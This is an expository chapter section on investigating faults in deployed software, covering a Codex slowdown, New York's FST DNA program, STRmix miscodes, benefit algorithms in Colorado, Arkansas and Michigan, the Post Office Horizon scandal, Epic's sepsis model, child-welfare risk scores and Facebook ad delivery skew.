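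Even a frank and thorough investigation can miss a fault. In the autumn of 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week in which a team of engineers did nothing but propose causes and test them. OpenAI moved all its staff onto the version that customers used, and the engineers began sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They found no single large cause, but they did find several small ones, including some older hardware that performed slightly worse and a sampling bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

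*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, describes a fault in Codex that OpenAI fixed after he reported its cause. From 1 October 2025, a security routine deleted certain settings before the main program started. Some users' computers needed those settings to find fast mathematical libraries. Without the settings, programs that Codex launched used slower methods and gave no error. In his test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.7 seconds. He reported the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold and thanked him.

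The fault was present throughout the October investigation. It can't explain the earliest complaints, which began around the launch of a new model on 15 September, and it affected only people with particular set-ups. OpenAI had looked for slowdowns and found no general one, but this one occurred in programs on users' own machines, so measurements of OpenAI's servers would probably not have shown it. The engineers had noticed Codex retrying some tasks with longer and longer time limits and attributed this to the model's persistence, but in some of those sessions the programs may have been running slowly. The user who found the fault had no access to OpenAI's logs, but he could read Codex's public source code and reproduce the slowdown.

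## What courts, inquiries and source-code reviews found

Defendants in New York could not read the source code of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), the medical examiner's program for comparing DNA. The laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases starting in 2011, and for over five years it refused to show defence experts the code, even if a court bound them to secrecy. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that in July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni found the code relevant to a gun case before her. She was the first judge to order the laboratory to hand it over.

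Police found two guns where the defendant, Kevin Johnson, had been staying with his former girlfriend in the Bronx. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. In *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, ProPublica took the first figure to mean that the DNA was 156 times more likely than not to include Johnson's. This is a common misreading. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each side's hypothesis, not how probable the hypotheses are. To get the odds that Johnson contributed, multiply the ratio by the odds before the test. If those were 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 156 raises them to 156 to 1,000, a probability of about 13%. If they were even, the probability is over 99%.

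### The data that FST dropped

FST analyzed 15 places in a person's DNA, called loci, where people differ. The variants at a locus are called alleles, and everyone carries two at each locus. FST calculated a likelihood ratio for every locus and multiplied the ratios together.

Nathaniel Adams, an engineer who reviewed the code for Johnson's defence, found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval. At each locus, it added up the frequencies of the sample's alleles in each of four reference populations. If the total reached 97% in any of them, the function removed the locus from the calculation without any indication in FST's output. The laboratory used this rule to deal with totals above 100%, which should never occur but sometimes resulted from errors in the data or in the assumed frequencies.

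In a hypothetical case where this matters, a suspect's first fourteen loci give a combined ratio of 20. At the fifteenth, he carries an allele that the sample lacks, and the ratio is 0.02. The product is 0.4, which favours excluding him. Without the fifteenth locus, the result is 20, which the laboratory's scale described as "moderate" support for including him. If the sample's alleles make up 97% of those in the population, and a person's two alleles are independent, only about 6% of people (1 − 0.97²) carry one that the sample lacks. For those people, the locus is evidence of innocence, but the function discards it.

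The programmers wrote in a comment that the function removes a locus if the total is greater than 0.97, but the code also removes it at exactly 0.97. Kitchin's team had the same trouble with "at least half" and "more than half". Here the difference hardly matters, because the comment and the code both contradict the published method, which used every locus.

The laboratory had tested FST on 439 mixtures of known origin, and New York's Commission on Forensic Science approved it on that basis. Soon after casework began in April 2011, staff found a problem with the program's mathematics that could skew results. They took FST offline, rewrote parts of the code, ran what the laboratory's Eugene Lien called a "performance check", and put it back into use that summer. They didn't repeat the full validation or tell the commission. Lien later said there was no need to, because the change had not affected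 the methodology.

Reading the code refuted Lien but did not show how much the change mattered. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues measured this in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* by running FST on the laboratory's own validation mixtures with the function on and off. The function dropped data in 104 of the 439 mixtures. The researchers compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them. In five of the 28,000 comparisons, the result changed from correctly excluding the person to wrongly including them.

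The paper concludes that the function skewed results towards false inclusion. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) likewise describes a serious flaw that tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. But four results changed in the opposite direction, from a false inclusion to a correct exclusion, and the counts in the paper's appendix add up to 23 false inclusions whether the function was on or off. The paper also contrasts its false-inclusion rate of 0.08% with the 0.03% in the laboratory's validation study. The function can't explain that difference, since the rate was the same without it.

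So the function could decide an individual's case without making FST wrong more often overall, at least in this test. The comparison also has a weakness, because nobody outside the laboratory has the original 2011 code and the researchers had to imitate it by switching off one function in a later version. Adams and two defence lawyers helped write the paper, but it reports finding no evidence of a deliberate attempt to disadvantage the defence.

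Most judges admitted FST's results. Mark Dwyer, a state judge, excluded them in two cases in 2014, before any outsider had seen the code, and in two more in October 2017. He did so because he doubted that scientists generally accepted the program. General acceptance is a legal test for admitting evidence, and it doesn't require a judge to decide whether the code is correct.

### Reading the code or running it

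New York largely replaced FST with STRmix, a commercial program. Its developers think critics expect too much from source code. Taylor, Bright and Buckleton (2017), in *A “Source” of Error*, wrote that every known coding error in STRmix had been found through its output, usually by comparing a result with a hand calculation. They thought it nearly impossible to spot subtle errors by reading the code. They also pointed out that a complete review would have to cover the Java language, Windows and the controllers inside the laboratory's instruments. They were willing to show experts the code under a confidentiality agreement.

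STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, last updated in May 2024, lists fifteen faults that affected likelihood ratios, and some of them support the developers' view. An outside laboratory found the first by repeating calculations by hand. In versions 2.6.0 to 2.6.2, settings could change unexpectedly depending on how fast different parts of the program ran, which varied with the computer and even with its type of disk. In the worst case, this altered the genetic-similarity setting, theta. A reviewer reading the code would have had to think of the specific timing that triggered the fault.

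Another fault on the list was in how STRmix generated random numbers, which it does from a starting number called a seed. Early versions calculated the seed by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second at which the program started. Between midnight and one in the morning the hour is 0, so every analysis started in that hour used the same seed, 0. Tests run during office hours would never reveal this fault, which a careful reader could find in one line of code.

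Several versions of STRmix also had an integer overflow error, like the one in binary search. They counted the steps of a simulation in a 32-bit number, which was too small for the longest runs. Programmers fixed this in one series of versions, then accidentally undid the fix while making the code more efficient. Most affected runs stopped with an error message, but a few finished and gave a wrong ratio, typically too low, which could exclude a person whose DNA was in the sample.

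Taylor and his co-authors observed that nobody had found a miscode by reading the code. This is weak evidence about how well reading works, because few outsiders had read the code and the people who ran the program every day were bound to make most of the discoveries. Their stronger point is that an error's effect should be compared with the ordinary variation between runs, which requires running the program. STRmix (2020) did this for a fault in version 2.3.07 by analysing the same DNA profiles with that version and the next. Results for true donors hardly changed, while those for non-contributors varied more.

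But the developer chose the profiles in that comparison. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, agree that source code reveals little about error rates, but they don't want to leave the testing to people with a stake in the result. The head of the company that makes TrueAllele, STRmix's rival, co-authored seven of eight published validation studies of the program and was thanked for his comments in the eighth. Abebe and colleagues would let the defence choose the test inputs and the measure of error, so that a defendant from a small, isolated population, for example, could find out how often the program wrongly includes people like him. The defence can't do this if it can only read the code. The Markup reports that defence experts in a TrueAllele case could at first only take notes by hand, and later won an electronic copy they could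 run and test.

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision was fair. Code can be hard to analyse, and a reader has no guarantee that the disclosed program is the one that made the decision. Disclosure is often unnecessary because cryptography offers other ways to check. An agency can publish a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope containing the program, and later prove that a particular decision came from that program without revealing the code.

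If the New York laboratory had made such a commitment to the version of FST that the commission approved, it could not have proved that its results from summer 2011 onwards came from that version. Defence lawyers would have known that something had changed, and could have asked what, five years before they saw the code. But a commitment proves only that an agency used the same program consistently, even if that program is faulty.

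### Benefit rules written into software

The law or a written policy determines who gets which public benefits, so these decisions look easier to check than analyses of DNA mixtures, but somebody still has to translate the rules into code. Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026) write in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* that many failures to comply with the law occur because software developers don't know or are confused about their legal obligations.

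The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron found that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system in the mid-2000s, and that pregnant women were among the people who lost Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Someone comparing the code with the regulations could have found such errors before the system processed any claims. The number of incorrect rules doesn't measure how many people were harmed, since one rule may affect thousands of claimants and another nobody.

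In January 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled and elderly people on Medicaid. Until then, the assessors who visited them had set the hours. The algorithm used about 60 answers from a long questionnaire to sort each person into a category, and the state set the hours for each category. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours a week. Her condition had not improved, but the new system gave her 32.

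Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, sued the state in federal court that year. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who had developed this family of algorithms, testified about how the algorithm worked. De Liban asked him to sort Ethel Jacobs, one of the plaintiffs, into a category himself, using her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the wrong calculation had been used for Jacobs and promised to restore her hours. This conformance test covered only one case, and it succeeded because the person who knew the specification best was testifying.

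The litigation brought out two faults in the software, which a contractor had supplied:

- The contractor had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, so the program gave wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly too few hours. The head of the company admitted this was its error.
- The company had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. Fries later reported to the state that this had reduced care for about 19% of all beneficiaries.

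Fries would not call the diabetes omission an error. New York used the same version, and he thought Arkansas could reasonably keep it, although his report found the more common version a slightly better match for the state. Whether the omission was a miscoding depends on which version Arkansas had adopted as its specification, and the state had never published a specification that claimants could check. Either way, nearly one in five people had lost care because of the omission, and they didn't know that anyone had chosen it.

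A state court then stopped the system for a different reason. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the court ruled in May 2018 that the department's public notice of the new rule had not explained the nature and significance of the change. The court barred the department from using the method for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The ruling would have applied even if the software had no errors, so the judge did not need to determine how often the program was wrong, and the judgment is not evidence about that.

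Michigan's MiDAS system accused people of fraudulently claiming unemployment benefits. The state's unemployment agency eventually reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement, and found 93% of them wrong. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that MiDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

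This figure is more informative than the count for Colorado because the agency reviewed everyone in a defined group, including people who had never complained. It is the share of accusations that were false, not the share of honest claimants who were accused. If a million honest people had filed claims during the period, 20,000 false accusations would mean the system had accused 2% of them. Both figures can be correct, but an official who quoted only the smaller one would make the program sound tolerable.

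### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

British subpostmasters run local post offices as their own businesses, and from around 2000 nearly all of them had to keep their accounts on the Post Office's Horizon system. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025) reports more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon's data, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts.

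The convictions rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. This rise, visible over many years of the system's use, should have alarmed somebody. But a better accounting system would also catch more thieves, and that explanation suited the Post Office. Investigators could not tell from the number of convictions alone whether Horizon was exposing more thefts or reporting false shortfalls. They would have had to check individual shortfalls against records independent of Horizon.

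A change in English law made such checks less likely. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer was working properly. Computer Weekly reports that Parliament dropped the requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which recommends changes to English law. Since then, the courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary", in the words of the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

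A defendant can rebut the presumption, but the evidence to the contrary is usually in error logs and bug reports that belong to the other side. The presumption also rests on a statistical mistake, because software that is right about almost every account can still be wrong about most of the shortfalls it reports. In an invented example, 10,000 branches each produce a monthly account, or 120,000 accounts a year. The software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 2,000, which makes 60 a year. Dishonest subpostmasters cause a real shortfall in one out of 4,000, which makes 30. The software is right about 99.95% of accounts, but two thirds of the shortfalls are false, and only the accounts with shortfalls reach a prosecutor.

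DIGIT reports the government's view that the Post Office convictions resulted from deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption could not protect against a party that misleads the court. The public inquiry supports the first claim. Its chairman, Wyn Williams, found in the first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data was accurate. The second claim is less convincing, because a prosecutor who has to demonstrate that a system is reliable can no longer win by staying silent, although they can still lie.

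Restoring section 69 might not be enough. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, considered both section 69 and the presumption that replaced it outdated. A certificate that a computer was "working properly" could mean only that it had not crashed, and Horizon could meet that standard while reporting a false shortfall.

The ministry asked for views in January 2025 and said that it might treat text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software produces. Campaigners in the House of Lords, who had already tried to overturn the presumption through a data bill, then proposed amendments to the Victims and Courts Bill. The version debated on 11 February 2026 would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). By 10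 March the campaigners had rewritten it. The new text, also published by Parallel Parliament, would abolish the presumption and require court rules that give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge such evidence.

GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reported that a minister, Lord Stockwood, had meanwhile said work was under way to bring the matter to its "logical conclusion". In the March debate, Lord Beamish complained that the "absurdity" of the presumption remained and asked the government to pursue the issue through the rules for criminal and civil cases. In September 2026 the ministry's page was still headed "Closed call for evidence". The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a dashboard for the inquiry's recommendations, which the government last updated on 13 October.

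The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes the cover-up of a software bug at the courts and tribunals service that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or apparently missing.

### Sorting the failures

Raji and colleagues wanted to challenge what they call the functionality assumption, the habit of debating an AI system's ethics without asking whether it works. They started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies that journalists and others had collected. They kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which somebody had described the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and in which the reported harm resulted from the technology failing. They tagged each case with what had gone wrong, and merged and regrouped the tags until they had four families:

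- *Impossible tasks*, such as inferring from a face whether somebody is a criminal.
- *Engineering failures*, in the design, in the implementation, or because a safety feature is missing.
- *Failures after deployment*, when conditions change, somebody attacks the system, or people use it in unexpected ways.
- *Communication failures*, when a seller overstates or misrepresents what a product can do.

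The first family covers a problem that Kitchin's list of miscodings and bugs leaves out. If no information in a photograph could reveal criminality, neither correcting the code nor observing the program under different conditions would help, and we can reject the system without running it.

Most of the cases in this section fit somewhere in the scheme, though few of the programs were AI in the usual sense.

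| Case | Closest category | What the category misses |
|---|---|---|
| FST | Implementation | The laboratory changed the program after validation and told nobody |
| Colorado's rules | Implementation | Little |
| Arkansas, cerebral palsy | Implementation | Claimants couldn't see how the program set their hours |
| Arkansas, diabetes | Design or implementation | Nobody had settled which version was correct |
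| MiDAS | Missing safety feature | The state took years to reverse the findings |
| Horizon | Implementation | The Post Office defended the data, and the law presumed it correct |

Raji and colleagues do not always draw a clear line between design and implementation. One of their examples is a formula that Idaho used to limit Medicaid spending on disabled people. Its makers had to discard two thirds of their records because of errors and nonsensical entries, but still built the formula from the rest. Raji and colleagues call this an implementation failure because the team did not validate its data properly. It could just as well be a design failure, since correctly coding the formula would have reproduced the problem.

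The right-hand column presents a more serious difficulty. Raji and colleagues deliberately focused on the product and set aside what they call "meta" failures in its surroundings. That makes sense for a study of whether products work, but it leaves out much of what turned a bug into a disaster at the Post Office, where a shortfall became a conviction only because people refused to doubt the computer. Someone who used the taxonomy to decide what to repair would correct the software but leave the prosecutors' conduct unchanged.

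The paper also says that deployed AI systems "often do not work". Its 283 cases can't show that failure is common, because the researchers chose only failures and did not count the systems that worked. The cases are good evidence of the different ways systems fail.

### Faults that nobody contested

A fault reaches a court record only if somebody notices a bad result, suspects the software rather than themselves, finds a lawyer, obtains the evidence and persists for years. Cases drop out at each step. Matthews and colleagues suggest that people believe a customer who reports a bug in a phone, but may just assume that a defendant who reports that a DNA program has wrongly identified him is guilty.

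The number of published cases depends as much on whether the people affected could fight a decision as on how often the program was wrong. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 decisions. System A makes 50 mistakes, and 40% of them become public because the people affected have lawyers, which gives 20 known mistakes. System B makes 200 mistakes about people without lawyers, and 2% become public, which gives 4. System A looks five times worse than B from the known cases, but B made four times as many mistakes.

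The results of appeals have the same problem. In Arkansas, 196 people had appealed against cuts to their care at one point, and nine (under 5%) had won. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who fought on procedural grounds. Yet the system had cut care for about 19% of beneficiaries through the diabetes omission alone. Reviewers could hardly correct a mistake that the department itself hadn't discovered. In internal emails, officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object, although they later leaned towards compensating them.

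In 2015 the company behind an English test for UK visa applicants used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to take it. Raji and colleagues cite the National Audit Office's figures. Of 58,459 tests, the company classified 58% as invalid and another 39% as questionable. About 12,500 people appealed against the resulting immigration decisions and 3,600 (29%) won, but only a fraction of them did so by disproving the accusation of cheating. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. The appeals could not narrow that range, because people won and lost for reasons unrelated to the voice recognition.

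Parliament quashed the 900 Horizon convictions as a group, in an Act that became law on 24 May 2024, because examining each one would have kept innocent people waiting for years. The Act was a sensible remedy, but some of those convicted may have taken money, and without individual reviews nobody will learn from these cases how often Horizon was wrong.

Measuring a failure rate requires examining every decision in a defined group, or a random sample of them, whether or not anyone complained. Michigan did this for MiDAS's automatic accusations. According to STRmix, after a fault surfaced in Queensland in 2014, laboratories examined every potentially affected case in Australia and New Zealand and found very few outside Queensland in which the ratio changed. In New York, defence lawyers asked the state's inspector general in 2017 to review the cases in which FST might have affected the outcome.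 The lawyers could not list all of those cases themselves because FST did not record when it dropped data.

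## Studies of deployed tools with their real data and users

Hospitals record what happens to each patient, so researchers can check a medical prediction program on every case it scored, including those nobody complained about. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan did this for a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Epic Systems, a health records software company, had released the program in 2018. Every hospital ran the same formula with the same coefficients, so if its accuracy varied between hospitals, the likely causes were differences in the patients, the records and how researchers measured accuracy, rather than the code.

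### One formula in many hospitals

The usual measure of accuracy for such a program is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Pick at random one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not. The AUROC is the probability that the first has the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(*S*₁ > *S*₀) + ½ Pr(*S*₁ = *S*₀),

where *S*₁ is the score of the patient who develops sepsis and *S*₀ the score of the other. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 2, 3 and 5. That makes six pairs, and the patient with sepsis scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Tossing a coin would give 0.5.

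Epic's fact sheet for its sepsis prediction model gave an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83, but Michigan researchers measured 0.63 in nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients.

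Both AUROC figures may be right. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about when sepsis begins, which matters because the program used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics at two o'clock, and the patient's score jumps at three, the jump helps the program distinguish patients with sepsis from the others but gives the doctor no new information. The Michigan researchers discarded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened, so their figure measures how well the program gives early warning.

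Later studies at other hospitals found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. TechTarget reports that researchers at Northwell Health reviewed studies of Epic's tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis program. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the program did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once.

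A program can stay accurate when it is moved to a new hospital. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch program in another health system's emergency departments and found AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960. Emergency departments may be an easier setting, though, because sepsis that patients have when they arrive seems easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long hospital stay.

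### The revised sepsis program

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently in the background, much like the shadow execution of the insulin programs. The new version's AUROC was higher at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, are much closer to these results than its earlier figures were to Michigan's.

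To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues found the alert threshold at which the program would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | AUROC | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

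Copying another hospital's threshold could lead to serious errors. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the program would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. The table also shows that a good AUROC does not guarantee trustworthy alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a patient flagged there was less likely to develop sepsis than one flagged in Oregon. The program wrongly flagged 12% of patients without sepsis in Oregon and only 4% at MetroHealth, but sepsis was so much rarer at MetroHealth that false alarms still made up a larger share of its alerts. The rarity of real shortfalls had the same effect in the Horizon example.

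The 60% detection rate excludes some patients with sepsis. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, so they excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all cases.

Doctors' responses to the alerts could also have affected the measured accuracy. The study counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor has ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders for a patient whose organs are already functioning poorly, the alert helps create a case that the study then counts as correctly predicted. Wong and colleagues note this risk, but they found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the change, which suggests that the effect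 was small. They could not say how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because every site had tuned the new version, and they did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. For many reports, they must decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means having someone investigate it. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to estimate the risk that somebody will report the child again and the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the report. During the period researchers studied, a removal score of 18 or more made the report a "mandatory screen-in",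 which a worker could screen out only with a supervisor's approval.

Until February 2019, a glitch caused some database queries to return zero when they should have returned a count or a "yes". The call workers didn't know about the glitch, but they could still look up the correct records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores with corrected inputs to compare what each worker saw with what they should have seen. The corrected score is still only a prediction, and some differences arose because people's roles in a case had changed since the call. The researchers excluded reports where the law gave workers no choice, leaving 11,802 from before and after the tool's introduction.

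Workers screened in 66% of the reports that the tool labelled mandatory and 57% of those that carried the label by mistake. Screening in a mislabelled report was not always a bad decision, since a report whose true score was just below the cut-off could still deserve an investigation.

The pattern was clearer when the tool showed a score that was too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Of the reports that investigators then visited, they opened a case for over half of those that should have scored higher and 15% of the others.

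De-Arteaga and colleagues interpret this as workers noticing and correcting the tool's mistakes. The insulin users had unknowingly compensated for a bug through their settings, whereas a call worker could compensate case by case, with the family's records on the screen. But the same pattern could appear if workers paid little attention to the score. Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 12. The first score is correct. The second should be 18, but the glitch turned the family's ten earlier reports into zero. A worker who sees those reports in the records sends an investigator, as she would have done without the tool, and so avoids its mistake without detecting it.

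Another of the paper's findings makes the tool's influence harder to judge. Before the tool, workers screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. The rise began in the month of the launch, and De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute it to the tool. Yet after the launch, workers screened in these reports at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If high scores caused the rise, the rate should have risen less for reports that wrongly showed low scores. Perhaps the glitch mostly affected families with long histories, whom workers would have investigated anyway, or perhaps something else changed at the hotline that month, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

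Researchers could test how workers respond to wrong scores by giving them false scores at random, but De-Arteaga and colleagues consider that unethical when children may be in danger. A glitch gave them a rare chance to observe real workers with wrong scores, but the affected cases were not randomly selected.

### New staff and old hands

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who had never worked without the tool would manage as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 11 senior workers, who had done the job before the tool arrived, with 16 junior workers who joined later and 49 temporary or occasional workers. The study adjusted for the allegations, month, supervisor and other details of each report.

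Junior workers' decisions followed the score a little more closely. Each extra point raised the chance of a screen-in by about 1.1 percentage points for junior workers and 0.8 for senior ones, or 21 and 15 percentage points over the whole scale from 1 to 20. However, Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well workers handled the glitch. Among reports with the same displayed score, workers at every level of experience were more likely to screen in those whose score was too low.

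Scores that were too high had much less effect than scores that were too low. Workers screened in reports with too low a score 12 percentage points more often than reports with a correct score, but screened in reports with too high a score only about 4 points less often. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that overestimates may be harder to spot, or that workers would rather investigate needlessly than leave a child in danger. The comparison also doesn't account for the size of each error, so overestimates may have had less effect because they were smaller.

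The glitch could also mislead an observer about racial disparities in workers' decisions. At the same displayed score, workers screened in reports about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than reports about white children. But the scores for white children were more often too high. Once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for whether each score was too high or too low, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. Someone who saw only the displayed scores might have blamed the workers for a difference that came largely from faulty data. The process as a whole may still be racially biased, because the tool's predictions depend on historical records that may contain bias.

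Senior and junior workers may have differed partly because they received different cases. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex reports to experienced staff, and the data may not capture what made those reports complex.

### What caseworkers said about the scores

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the discussions that took place between score and decision, which a dataset of scores and decisions doesn't show. They studied a different tool in Douglas County, Colorado, where small teams meet to decide which reports to investigate. In a randomised trial, some teams could see the tool's score. The researchers transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 reports, only some of which had a score.

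The teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a provisional decision before looking at the score. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. If a high or low score agreed with their decision, they said so and moved on. They found scores in the middle useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, but nobody discussed it.

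When the score differed from their own judgment, caseworkers usually found a reason to discount it. They guessed that the tool gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or pointed out that it did not take the new report into account. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the county had already investigated them. Some of the caseworkers' guesses about the tool were wrong. For example, they expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records.

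Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had screened out an allegation of physical abuse for lack of information but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. The other concerned an allegation of sexual abuse, and colleagues already had an open case on the child. A score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about leaving the allegation to those colleagues, so the team alerted them and proposed a joint investigation.

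The caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their own judgment. If Douglas County had had Allegheny's glitch, a team that had already decided to screen a report out would probably have accepted a falsely low score. Someone who looked only at the cases where staff overruled the tool would think the staff examined its scores critically, and would miss how little they examined the scores that matched their judgment.

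Across the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between score and decision. They take this to confirm that scores rarely changed caseworkers' minds, but even caseworkers who ignored the score could produce an association if their decisions and the scores reflected the same signs of danger. The lack of one suggests that the scores and decisions depended on different things, such as the family's past and the seriousness of the latest allegation. The estimate is also so imprecise that a ten-point increase in score could still raise the odds of an investigation by about 80%.

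Workers in Allegheny saw the score before deciding and needed permission to ignore a high one, while those in Douglas County, Colorado, saw it after a group had decided. That difference could explain why the score seems to have mattered more in Allegheny, but the counties also differed in their staff, families and software. The recordings date from soon after Douglas County introduced its tool, when some staff admitted they had not read the training material, and staff may have become more comfortable with it since.

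### Advertisements with the same target audience

A tool's results can also depend on conditions other than its users' choices and its input records. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, a budget, some text and an image. Each time Facebook has space to show somebody an advertisement, it holds an auction that favours advertisements it predicts that person will find relevant. If mostly men see a job advertisement, the advertiser may have aimed it at men, or Facebook's delivery system may have selected them.

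In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought advertisements for different jobs and gave them all the same target audience and budget. They ran the advertisements at the same time so that each faced the same rival advertisers and the same people online. The advertiser's targeting therefore could not explain any difference in who saw them. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

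Facebook reported where an ad's viewers were but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina to target white voters in some areas and Black voters in others. They could then infer viewers' race from their location. They also swapped the areas to check that the places themselves weren't causing the difference.

The skew could still have come from users, if men clicked on lumber advertisements more often and Facebook's system learned from this. To check, the researchers made images so transparent that people saw only a blank space, though software could still read them. The audiences were skewed in nearly the same way as with visible images. Facebook's software was therefore classifying the images and choosing viewers accordingly. Raising the daily budget for one advertisement, with no other change, also moved its audience from over 55% men to under 45%,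 probably because competing advertisers bid more for women's attention.

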